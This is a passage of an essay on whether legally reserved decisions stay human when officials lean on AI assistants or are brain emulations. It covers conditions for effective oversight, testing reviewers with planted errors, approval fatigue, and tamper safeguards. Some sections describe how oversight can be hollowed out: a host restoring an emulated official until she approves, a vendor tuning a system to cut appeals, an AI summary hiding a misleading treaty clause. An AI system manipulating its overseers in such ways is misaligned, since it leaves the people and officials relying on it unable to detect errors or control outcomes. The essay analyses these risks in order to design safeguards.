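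In a constitutive role, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, while in a corrective role, a person can step in to stop the system. Baum and Laux don't treat the constitutive role as the better one, because a compulsory sign-off counts as constitutive however routine it is. They think Article 22 of the GDPR naturally reads as requiring a constitutive human, which a rubber stamp could formally satisfy. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which they regard as a corrective role. An alert person who can stop a system may protect the public better than a bored person whose approval it needs.

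Being necessary to a decision is a poor measure of authorship. A clerk who must press "send" before a letter goes out is necessary to it but decides nothing. Conversely, if two votes on a three-person parole board are enough to release a prisoner, the board could decide without any one of its members. No member is then constitutive on a strict reading, yet each takes part in the decision. A drafter could fix the parole board case by applying the definition to the humans as a group, but the clerk would still meet it.

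Baum and Laux also distinguish complementary from hybrid thinking. A radiologist who looks at a scan, considers the patient's history and then weighs an AI system's warning is thinking in a complementary way, because she could in principle have reached the same judgement without the warning. A surgeon who sees hidden tissue through an augmented-reality display is thinking in a hybrid way, because her judgement could not have had the same content without the display. They accept that there are many degrees between the two.

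The difference can matter even when the person does not make the main decision. In one example, a hospital doctor supervises software that warns of patients in danger. After long use, she has come to judge danger much as the software is built to detect it. She can still overrule it, but she does so using ideas she partly absorbed from it, and she may miss the same dangers it misses.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

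Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system. Their first condition is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to tell when something is wrong and what would help, though she doesn't need perfect knowledge.

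The third condition, self-control, requires that she be able to choose and carry out any of the available actions. Someone who supervises a fleet of driverless cars may lose this ability if the work is so uneventful that no normal person could keep her mind on it. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, so a supervisor who sees the danger but doesn't care about it fails. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so that effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

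These four conditions are for catching errors, which is only one reason to reserve a decision for a human. A judge who meets all four may still show a defendant no respect. But the conditions are much more demanding than simply requiring a human signature. California's definition of human involvement includes close counterparts to only two of them, causal power and epistemic access.

### A tightly coupled pair

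Suppose a parole board member has worked with the same AI system for three years. It reads every file before she does, marks the passages that matter and answers her questions. It has learned which considerations persuade her, and she has picked up its tendency to flag unstable housing. The law requires her signature, but when she decides to refuse parole, neither she nor anyone else can say which of the reasons began with her.

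Her role is constitutive, since nothing happens until she signs. She also has causal power, because the board will follow her if she refuses. Her epistemic access is harder to assess. She knows a great deal about each prisoner, but mostly from passages the system chose, and if it left out a letter from the victim, she would have no reason to look for one. Her self-control depends partly on whether she has time to disagree with the system and whether her managers hold disagreement against her. Her intentions are good, but Sterz and colleagues' condition covers only her intentions, and the vendor may have tuned the system to produce decisions that prisoners seldom appeal.

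So she may meet all four conditions in ordinary cases but lack epistemic access in the unusual ones, where the public most needs her. The SCHUFA test doesn't help much here because it works when a machine produces a score that a court can compare with the outcome. This system shapes her view gradually and may never issue a recommendation.

The board could learn more by having her decide some cases without the system. The judgement is probably hers if she usually reaches the same result, only more slowly, and probably not if she no longer knows how to begin. Needing help does not by itself prove that the judgement isn't hers, since a judge who can't read the file without her glasses is still the one judging. Her dependence matters if she needs the system for an opinion about the file, not just for access to it.

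### What a reviewer's record can show

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer at a benefits agency receives 1,000 recommendations from an AI system. The agency has replaced 100 of them with recommendations it knows to be wrong, without telling her which ones, and will correct these before they affect anyone. She approves 988 and rejects 12, of which eight are planted errors.

The approval rate of 98.8 per cent provides very little information on its own. A perfect reviewer would have had the same rate if the system had been right 988 times out of 1,000. An agency that published only this figure could cite it as evidence of an excellent system, and a critic could cite it as evidence that reviewers approve decisions without checking them.

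She caught 8 per cent of the planted mistakes, so she is a weak check. Allowing for chance, her true rate is probably between 4 and 15 per cent. Suppose the system also makes 18 mistakes in the other 900 cases, a rate of 2 per cent. If those are as hard to spot as the planted ones, she will catch one or two, and 16 or 17 will reach applicants.

But something in the files does influence her, because she rejected 8 per cent of the planted errors and only 0.4 per cent of everything else (4 out of 900). We won't know whether those four rejections were right until somebody reopens the files.

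None of this settles whether the decisions were hers. A bad decision can still be a person's own, as a jury's sometimes is, and even a careful reviewer might miss most errors if they are very subtle. To test this more directly, the agency could take pairs of closely matched files and attach a recommendation to grant to one and to refuse to the other. If she follows the recommendation nearly every time, the recommendation is determining the result, not the file. If it hardly changes her decisions, she is using her own judgement, good or bad.

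Both methods have weaknesses. An agency that wants a flattering result can plant obvious errors, and a reviewer who knows about the tests may be more alert when she expects one.

### One bit of information

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options, whether it approves a parking permit or a 900-page treaty. Predictable answers carry less. If someone says yes with probability p, her answers carry an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits each. The benefits reviewer says yes with probability 0.988, so her answers average about 0.09 bits, and almost everything in the documents she approves came from somewhere else.

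Other arrangements let a person contribute much more. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the mathematics of computation to distinguish three of them, illustrated with a route planner. In "trivial monitoring", the planner offers one route and the driver can take it or stop. In "endpoint action", she picks from several finished routes. In "involved interaction", she and the planner settle the route through repeated exchanges, on everything from where to travel to the number of stops. Her answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one route from about a million, far more than she could read through in a list.

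Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction offers the best prospects for safety and human agency, because the human's values enter at many points. They also find that the more the human and the machine interact, the easier it is to explain the result but the harder it is to say who is responsible for it. Both effects are strongest in a tightly coupled hybrid, where the two interact the most.

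Even so, a single bit, a yes or no, can be a real decision. A head of state who signs a treaty has usually written none of it. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, so although assent is legally necessary, it is predictable, and hardly anyone regards it as the monarch's decision. American presidents can also only accept or reject a bill's text, but they have vetoed more than 2,500 bills, and everybody who drafts one takes account of a possible veto. Information theory measures how many alternatives a choice rules out, but not how much depends on the choice or how well the chooser understood it.

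The president will often have contributed earlier too, by choosing advisers and telling negotiators what she would accept. She can ask several people who dislike one another what is in the text. If an AI system drafted the treaty, summarised it for her and answered her questions, a misleading clause could go unnoticed at all three stages. Her signature would mean much more if her own lawyers had read the draft.

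Sometimes a signature serves a purpose other than contributing to the content of a decision. A minister who signs an extradition order, for example, adds little to it but becomes answerable for it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list many roles that a human may play in an automated process, including correcting errors, respecting dignity, bearing accountability and adding friction. They argue that lawmakers tend to insert a human without saying which role she should fill, and then put her in a position where she can't fill it.

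### Whether the AI could be part of the person's mind

One philosophical argument would make much of this unnecessary, because it implies that a trusted tool's contribution can belong to the person who uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They say that a process we would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts when it happens outside.

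They apply this only to objects that meet certain conditions. Otto always has the notebook, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds in it. He also consciously accepted each entry earlier, though they were unsure whether this last condition was essential. An AI assistant that someone carries all day could easily meet the first three. The parole board member's system would then be part of her mind, and it would make no sense to ask which of them had decided.

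The argument is attractive when applied to disabled people. Few would want a court to say that Otto's plans aren't his own because he keeps them on paper, or that a patient's plans aren't their own because their memory depends on a chip.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A pencil is connected to a mathematician while she works, but it doesn't do mathematics. This objection is weaker against an AI system, which might do the mathematics better than she could. It may then seem natural to describe the two as colleagues, which would mean that the AI's thoughts are not hers.

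A more practical objection is that Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas an AI assistant is trained by a maker whose purposes may include selling things. The maker can change the assistant overnight, and the user may not notice. The assistant also produces opinions she has never considered, so she can't have accepted them earlier, whereas Otto had already accepted the address in his notebook. Defenders could rightly answer that parents, schools and newspapers also put ideas into people's heads without asking, but a maker can shift the judgement of ten thousand officials in the same direction overnight, which no newspaper can do.

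Automatic trust also causes a problem when the human is meant to be a check on the AI. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically. In the benefits agency, automatic trust lets 92 wrong recommendations through. The better an assistant meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of its user's mind, the less the user can oversee it.

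Clark and Chalmers also saw that if they were right, tampering with someone's notebook could be as serious as harming the person. If their argument also covers an official's AI system, a vendor's update should be treated as a change to the official's mind. That would justify stricter control over the vendor, and perhaps the fresh election suggested earlier for officials who undergo radical enhancement. The argument may be right about Otto, but it gives a drafter little reason to stop asking where an official's opinions come from.

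### What experiments have found

The best-known summary of the evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, from 2020 to mid-2023, that compared humans, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make decisions, and the combination did better in tasks where they created content. Working together helped when the humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made the result worse when the AI was better.

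Those systems are now several generations old. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, adding a human should lower performance in more of them. The old experiments can't show how large the drop would be, and designers have since had time to improve how people and AI systems share work.

This also doesn't mean that the human should be removed from the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: a person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the third, but few rules that require a human decision depend on it. A bank employee who wrongly delays ten harmless payments and stops one ruinous fraud that the software missed makes more mistakes than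 the software would have made alone, but the bank may still be much better off with her.

The newer worry is that using AI makes people worse at checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this worry to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves. A user who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop reading what she approves, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". The agent also produces plans, messages and code faster than she can follow. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

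Her skills may decline as well, because she gets less practice at the work she is supposed to check. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so careless approvals could make later systems worse.

Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some of which rely on users' self-reports. Decades of research on automation support the general pattern, but its strength among people who supervise today's AI agents is much less certain. The pattern is serious enough to affect how a rule should work. A reviewer who meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions in her first week may fail two of them a year later, even though she is the same person with the same job description.

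### Criteria a rule could use

A rule requiring most of a decision to be human would be unworkable, because contributions to a decision don't divide into shares. If neither a parole board member nor her AI system could have reached a conclusion alone, each was necessary to all of it. Drafters need conditions that somebody can check, though each has a drawback.

The easiest requirement to meet is a named person's signature. It causes no delay and gives the public someone to blame. But it is no evidence that the signer thought about the decision, and she may be punished for mistakes she had no realistic chance of catching.

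A caseload limit gives the benefits reviewer that chance. At ten minutes a file, she would need about 167 hours to review her 1,000 recommendations, or roughly a month of full-time work. At thirty seconds a file, she could finish in little more than a working day. The agency would have to pay for the extra time or let applicants wait, and some reviewers would spend that time on something else. She would also need protection from managers who penalise disagreement.

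The rule could require the person deciding to reach her own view in a random sample of cases before seeing the system's recommendation. With a sample of one in twenty, she would decide 50 of the 1,000 files this way. The sample would keep her in practice and show how far her judgement differs from the system's. Those 50 decisions would be slower, and some would be worse than with help from the start, so she should be free to change her mind after seeing the recommendation and record why.

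Planted errors are the best measure of the reviewer's value as a check, but testing her this way takes a lot of work. If her true catch rate is half, a test with 25 errors could easily show a rate anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, and a test with 100 would still have a margin of about ten points either way. Someone independent of her employer has to write the errors. The test also works only when there is a right answer, as there is for an income calculation but often isn't for a parole decision.

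An official whose decision seriously affects one person could be required to explain it aloud and answer questions without the AI system's help. Written reasons are less useful because the system can write them. Oral questioning takes time, and it favours fluent speakers. An official who speaks through a brain–computer interface would therefore need to keep the device that decodes her speech, but go without the assistant that suggests what to say.

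As a last condition, the rule could forbid the tool's maker to change the tool between the start of a case and the decision. This would address the worry about overnight updates, but the agency may have to keep using a version with a known fault until the case ends. The rule could also require somebody else to prepare the summary whenever the maker has an interest in the result, so the agency may have to pay for a second source.

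A school that suspends ten pupils a year can do several of these at once. The principal can read each file, form a view before seeing the program's recommendation, and answer the parents' questions without consulting the program. An agency that handles a million claims can't do that for each claimant. It can test its reviewers on samples, but if they follow the program's recommendation nearly every time, it would be better to call the decisions automated and give claimants a real chance to have a human reconsider them.

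## Brain emulations: whether an uploaded person can hold a human's seat

Unlike a human–AI hybrid, an emulated official may do all of her own thinking. But whoever drafts a rule reserving decisions for humans has to ask whether she is the person the voters elected, and who controls the computer she runs on.

### From a brain to a program

Making an emulation would take four steps: preserving a brain, scanning it, reconstructing its wiring and running a model of it. Preservation can work only if the brain's structure can hold memories without constant activity. There is good evidence that it can. In some operations surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major impact on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memories are probably more fragile, so an emulation of a judge who died during a trial might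 remember the law but have forgotten the testimony heard that morning.

The main scanning method destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

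To turn a connectome into a working model, modellers have to estimate how strongly one neuron affects another, because the images reveal little about the molecules that determine this. Ideally, they would use recordings of the same brain while it was alive, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out single electrical spikes. The finished model also needs a real or virtual body to supply its sensations and carry out its movements.

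Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulations from simulations. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means that works, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The two may be impossible to tell apart until somebody asks a question unlike any earlier ones, and difficult official decisions often raise such questions.

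### Flies, mice and people

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The largest so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour even with AI help, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, is helping to map a larval zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the count for a mouse at about 70 million, and Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) gives the usual figure of 86 billion for a human.

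| Animal | Neurons | State of the wiring map | Human neurons for each of its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete | 285 million |
| Larval zebrafish | About 140,000 | Scanned, with tracing under way | About 600,000 |
| Fruit fly (brain and nerve cord) | 166,700 | Complete | About 500,000 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with corrections continuing | About 1,200 |
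| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | 1 |

Mapping a human connectome at the fly project's rate would take about 23 million years of labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The largest human sample is 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Better tracing software could greatly reduce the cost, and the newest methods already make far fewer errors than earlier ones.

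In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, showed a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate, using a model of a real fly's brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's description, but Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes a model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, but the neurons are highly simplified, and learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing. Its designers set by hand how signals from the brain affect the body, and separately trained software moves the legs. Learning is among the most important of the missing parts when a decision is reserved for humans, because a juror who couldn't learn from the evidence couldn't do the job, however lifelike she was.

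Neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could emulate a particular person. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them in late 2024. The median respondent saw a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would in theory be enough to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The figure rose to 62 per cent if there were also recordings from the same brain before preservation. The median forecasts for a first emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a one-in-ten chance of a human emulation by 2075. Response rates were only 7 per cent in one invited group and 12 per cent in the other. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey and could speed up tracing and modelling, so the dates may be too late. It will do less to speed up recordings from living human brains, which are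 limited by what surgeons can safely put inside a skull.

### Whether the emulation is the same person

Suppose a school board member dies at sixty with two years of her term left. Her emulation starts up a week later and asks for her seat back.

The emulated board member has a good claim to be the same woman on the psychological view of personal identity, which holds that an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits makes someone the same person over time. Derek Parfit examined this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth, then builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers stepping into the machine and carries on with the traveller's plans, much as the emulation would carry on with the board member's.

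Parfit then supposed that the machine left the original alive. Two people would have the traveller's memories, but they couldn't both be the traveller, because they are two different people. He concluded that identity matters less than we think, and that we should care about the psychological connection itself, which one person can have with two successors.

Eric Olson and other defenders of a biological view hold that each of us is an animal, which existed before it could think and might outlive its mind in a coma. An animal can't move into a computer, so on this view the board member is dead and the emulation is a newcomer with her memories. This fits the way the law treats birth and death, but it conflicts with what most people would say about some transplants. If surgeons moved her cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of her thinking, into another body, most people would say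 that she went with it, while Olson has to say that she stayed behind.

Bernard Williams gave a reason in the 1950s to think that a copy is always a new person. He imagined a man who wakes up with the memories and character of Guy Fawkes, the seventeenth-century plotter. The man's brother might wake up the same way. They can't both be Fawkes and neither has the better claim, so Williams concluded that neither is, and that the first man would have been no closer to being Fawkes without the brother. Defenders of the psychological view often reply that a person survives only if there is exactly one successor. This has the strange result that an uploaded board member would no longer be the board member if somebody in another building started a second copy.

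An experiment can't settle the argument, because these philosophers could agree on every physical and psychological fact about the emulation and still reach different answers. A legislature would do better to write rules that work whichever answer is right than to choose one itself.

### Replacing a brain bit by bit

David Chalmers's 2010 essay on the singularity contains the best-known argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of a patient's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. After 100 months, the whole brain is artificial. The patient has gone to work and recognised his children throughout, and it isn't plausible that he died in any particular month. If he survived that, it is hard to see why the same procedure done in an hour would kill him, and replacing his brain in an hour is not very different from scanning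 it and then uploading it.

Chalmers also gave the opposing argument. If a scan left the original person unharmed, he would clearly still be himself and the upload would be somebody else. Killing him wouldn't turn the upload into him. Chalmers found both arguments forceful but was more confident about gradual replacement, which he said he would be happy to undergo.

The monthly argument resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which pulling out one hair never makes a man bald but pulling out all of them does. A critic could say that the patient gradually stops existing, with no date of death. Chalmers argued in 1995 that consciousness, at least, would not fade away gradually. His reason was that if it did, the patient would sincerely report seeing bright red while experiencing almost nothing, even though his reasoning was intact. Some people blinded by brain damage do insist that they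 can see, but their reasoning is impaired.

A rule could set a cutoff without solving the puzzle, for example by no longer counting a person as human once half the brain is artificial, at roughly the 43-billionth replaced neuron. This threshold would be as arbitrary as a voting age of eighteen, but harder to apply. A birth certificate proves someone's age, while no document or scan can count replaced neurons. A patient at 49 per cent might also refuse treatment to keep a seat.

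In *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, an online dialogue, Helm-Burger counts an emulation as human as long as it runs and changes only by rules that scientists have measured in real neurons. No outside program could monitor or adjust its neurons, and it could not grow more of them than a biological brain could. Helm-Burger worries that a competitive economy would push emulations to edit themselves to care more about work. Each edited version would care less about everything else and be more willing to make the next edit. These limits address that danger well, but Helm-Burger acknowledges that an emulation that obeyed them could still run very fast and copy itself cheaply.

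For most reserved decisions, it would be better to ask whether anyone can copy, restart or rewrite the person's mind. Even if 80 per cent of a patient's brain is artificial, the patient is about as hard to duplicate as anyone else if the circuits are sealed and nobody can read the remaining neurons. Another patient might have only a tenth of the brain replaced, but in the parts that weigh risks, and with circuits that the maker updates every night. An inspector can examine the device and the maker's access to it without deciding how much of the patient is left.

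### The right person and a fit one

Some roles belong to a particular individual. If a man's will names his sister as executor, a stranger with the same skills can't take her place, because he chose her. If she uploads, a court has to either decide whether the emulation is his sister or find out what he would have wanted. An elected seat is similar, because voters chose a particular candidate.

Other roles need only a suitable kind of mind. Any citizen who is eligible and impartial can serve on a jury, for example. Even if an emulation is a new person, she may still reason, sympathise and make mistakes as humans do. Being new would count against her only where the rule requires something that a new person lacks, such as a year's residence in the district.

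Being the same person doesn't make her fit for the seat either. A surgeon with advanced dementia is still the person who earned the licence. An emulation might keep all her memories but lose her sense of danger because the model left out a hormone. Examiners would need to test her judgement on new cases of the kind the original decided. She would remember the old cases, so agreeing with the original's decisions on them might show only a good memory. Since the original couldn't supply answers to the new cases, examiners could compare her answers with the pattern of the original's past decisions, or they could stop testing for likeness and test whether she does the job well.

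### Death, inheritance and a living original

Under existing law, the emulation would fairly clearly not keep the school board seat. California treats someone as dead when circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, and a public office there falls vacant when its holder dies. Her heart would still have stopped, even if her lawyer argued that her brain's functions had resumed on a computer. Proof that she was the same person would not change the result. She would need a new appointment or election, and the law would still have to make her eligible. That seems right, since the voters had no chance to consider who would run the emulation.

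Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, describes three legal statuses an emulation might have. The emulation could be property, or something like human remains that the family must treat with respect; it could have some protection from abuse without being a person, roughly as livestock do; or it could be a human person. Muzyka's argument for personhood starts from prosthetics. A man with an artificial arm is still human, and so is a patient with an artificial part in her brain, so a person whose whole brain is a prosthesis should be human too. The argument assumes that the original person survives the last replacement, which the biological view denies.

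Giving emulations the status of livestock would be especially dangerous where a decision is reserved for humans. Muzyka suggests that such emulations could do hazardous jobs that need "the human factor". A company that needed a human to approve its decisions could then use an emulation that had no right to refuse the work.

If the emulation is the same person as the original, she keeps her fortune and her debts, as Muzyka points out, and her children might never inherit. If she is a new person, the original's family inherits everything, perhaps including the contract for the computer the emulation runs on. A widower who could stop paying for that computer would have considerable influence over how she votes. If the original is in a coma, turning off life support might count as suicide, as euthanasia or, in Muzyka's comparison, as throwing away an organ that no longer works.

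The original could also be alive and well, if scanning ever becomes harmless. Muzyka considers three arrangements for this case. First, the family could keep the emulation paused until the original dies, though the emulation would then wake up years out of date. Second, the original could act as the emulation's guardian for three to five years and countersign most of what she does. Muzyka objects that an emulation of a five-year-old would then become a legal adult while the original was still ten. Third, the law could treat the emulation from the start as the original's adult descendant. She would have the same surname and full responsibility for her acts, but not the original's copyrights or board seats.

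The descendant model suits reserved decisions best. Under it, the seat stays with the person who won it, and when that person dies the emulation does not inherit it, just as a daughter would not. The guardian model is less suitable because it would let the original person direct two deciders at once.

In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a 2021 JURIST commentary, law professors João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the television comedy *Upload* to show how an emulation might end up with no status. In the series, dying people pay a company to run their minds in a virtual resort. If uploads count as machines, they can't be authors, and any rights in what they write belong to their host. They also can't change this by contract, because they lack the capacity to make one. The hero accepted the company's terms on a hospital trolley, and his girlfriend now controls the account.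 Marinotti and Lubin observe that account holders can delete, freeze or alter the uploads they pay for. Activists in the series campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, but no one campaigns on behalf of existing uploads.

Marinotti and Lubin argue that Californian courts would enforce the company's terms unless they were so harsh as to be "unconscionable", and that a court would see no harshness towards someone who wasn't a person. The last step is doubtful because the customer was a living person when he accepted the terms, and Californian courts judge unfairness as of the time of the agreement. A court could find it unconscionable to make a dying man sign away all say over what happened to him afterwards. Their broader point is sound, though. Ordinary rules about software and contracts could strip uploads of their rights by default, without a vote in any legislature and even without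 laws like Ohio's bill, which would class uploads as AI.

### Running her until she says yes

Muzyka describes an emulation without rights as its owners would see it: "We can play you, we can freeze you, we can rewind you". Some of these powers have attractive uses. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes how a host could save a copy of a rested worker and restore it whenever she tired. A host could also edit out the effects of boredom or imitate the effects of a drug. A safety inspector who was always rested would miss fewer cracks. But a host who can remove her boredom could also remove some of her caution, and might do so just before a hearing.

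Restoring a saved copy can corrupt a decision even if nobody edits the emulation. Suppose an emulation sits alone as a licensing officer, and the company that runs her wants a licence. She is inclined to refuse, but her answer varies a little with the order in which she reads the papers and with random noise in the model, so she would approve in 5 per cent of runs. The company saves her state before the hearing. Each time she refuses, it restores her and holds the hearing again, until she approves.

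If the runs are independent, the chance that she refuses in all of n runs is 0.95ⁿ. For 60 runs this is 0.046, so there is about a 95 per cent chance of at least one approval, and the average number of approvals is three. With 90 runs the chance of at least one rises to 99 per cent. Even if an officer would approve only once in a hundred runs, 300 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one approval. A computer that could run all the copies at once would take no longer than a single hearing.

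The company deletes the refusals and publishes one approval. That approval would pass every authorship test discussed so far, because she read the whole file, meant to approve, had time to stop and could explain her reasons aloud without help. The recording is genuine. The fault lies in how the company selected the run, so nobody could find it by examining that run alone.

Companies can already submit a new application to an official who refused them, but a biological official remembers the old one and may resent being asked again. Lawyers rehearse cases before mock juries, but they can't rehearse with the actual jurors. The host of an uploaded official can rehearse with the official herself. After ten refusals, it may know which argument bothers her most and rewrite the application to avoid it, instead of relying on luck.

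### Safeguards against tampering

The most important safeguard is that nobody with an interest in the decision should control the computer that runs the uploaded person. If the decision is about a licence, a court could operate the computer. In a case against the government, the court's technicians might also be under pressure, so the rule could require two separate bodies to agree before anyone starts, pauses, copies or restores her.

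The hosts should register each run by number, before it begins, in a log that outsiders hold. The first run should be final. If the power fails halfway through, the result should count as a refusal, because otherwise a host could cut the power whenever the uploaded person seemed to be leaning towards no. This rule gives opponents of the licence a reason to cut the power, so an unexplained failure should lead to an inquiry and a hearing before a different decision-maker.

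Outsiders could detect editing between sessions with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from her entire saved state. If the hash at the start of Tuesday's session differs from the hash at the end of Monday's, someone has changed her. The hash can't reveal editing during a session, because thinking constantly changes her state. To check for that, an auditor could repeat the session from the same starting point, with the same inputs and random numbers, and see whether it ends in the same state. But if emulations are conscious, this would make someone live through the hearing again.

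She could do little of this checking herself. In a hidden run, the host could show her yesterday's date and replay her husband's messages, and she could not tell that it was her fortieth hearing.

None of this would reveal a stolen copy running in another country. The authorities could reduce a thief's advantage by keeping some evidence secret until the hearing begins and having other people choose the questions, though an applicant will always know its own application. Where the stakes are high and the authorities can't be confident that they control every copy, they shouldn't give an emulation sole power to approve anything. An emulation who marks school essays needs much less protection, because few people have enough at stake in a grade to steal a copy.

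### Models trained on one person's words

Vendors can already offer a language model trained on what a person has said or written, which is much cheaper than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce her style and opinions well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of her brain. If someone asks about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. A true emulation would remember the holiday or say that she didn't remember it.

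Such models can be convincing. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained one on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked experts to pick Dennett's real answer from a set that included four of the model's. The experts were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built models of about a thousand people from two-hour interviews. The models predicted their subjects' answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But survey questions are the kind that an interview prepares a model to answer. We can't infer much from either result about how a model would handle a question its subject had never thought about.

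The term "digital twin" adds to the confusion. Stanford scientists plan to train an AI model, which they call a digital twin of the human brain, on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports. The model may be valuable for research, but it would not be an emulation of any of the volunteers, because such scans can't pick out single neurons. A statute that let "digital twins" hold seats reserved for humans might still cover it.

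A stronger case for relying on a model comes from medicine. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what treatment the patient would have chosen. A 2006 review found that relatives guessed correctly only about 68 per cent of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on the patient's messages and other records. If it were right 80 per cent of the time, more patients would get the treatment they wanted, and relatives would bear less of the burden of deciding.

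There are good reasons to be cautious about such a model. Most people write little about ventilators in their emails, and people who dread a disability when healthy often adapt to it. A hospital that needed the bed could adjust the model, and nobody can ask the unconscious patient whether the model was right. The model is probably best used as evidence for a relative, who still makes the decision and may know that the patient recently changed their mind.

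Accuracy matters so much here because the aim is to find out what one person would have wanted, but it would not make the model a suitable member of a parole board. Even if the model perfectly predicted how a dead judge would have voted, the prisoner would have nobody to hold responsible, and the vendor could retrain the model. Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues argue in *Who Owns My AI Twin?* that people should own the models made from their data. Ownership would help a teacher stop a company from selling an imitation of her, but it wouldn't make the imitation a teacher. A drafter who wants to admit emulations should define them by how they are built, from the structure of a particular brain, and should state that a good imitation is not enough.

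### Christiano's imaginary deliberator

An emulation could determine a decision without anyone running it. In 2012 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to give a very capable AI system its goals. Nobody can write down everything that people value, but a programmer might define the goals as whatever a certain person would write down after thinking for long enough. Researchers would collect a lot of data about a volunteer's behaviour or brain and define the volunteer mathematically, roughly as the simplest program that accounts for the data. They would then define a virtual environment in which this program has an immensely powerful computer and as much time as it wants. The program's final output would be the AI's goals.

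The AI could not calculate that output, but it could make reasonable guesses, as mathematicians do about quantities that nobody can compute. It might be confident from the start, for example, that the volunteer would not want everyone dead. The proposal is attractive because the volunteer would have far more time and help than any real committee. In a sense it also keeps the decision entirely human, since a human mind would choose every goal. But the volunteer's choice never takes place, and the only reasoning actually carried out is the AI's, about what the volunteer would have done.

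One objection is that the simplest program that fits the data may not be an emulation of the volunteer. It might match everything the researchers recorded and then behave quite differently in new situations. Christiano himself later argued that such a definition might pick out a program containing other intelligent beings trying to influence the result. Another objection is that even a faithful emulation might not stay sane or keep the same values through thousands of years of solitary thought. Simulated companions might help, but someone would have to choose them. And if the AI simulated the deliberation in detail to improve its guess, it might create a conscious being trapped in the simulation.

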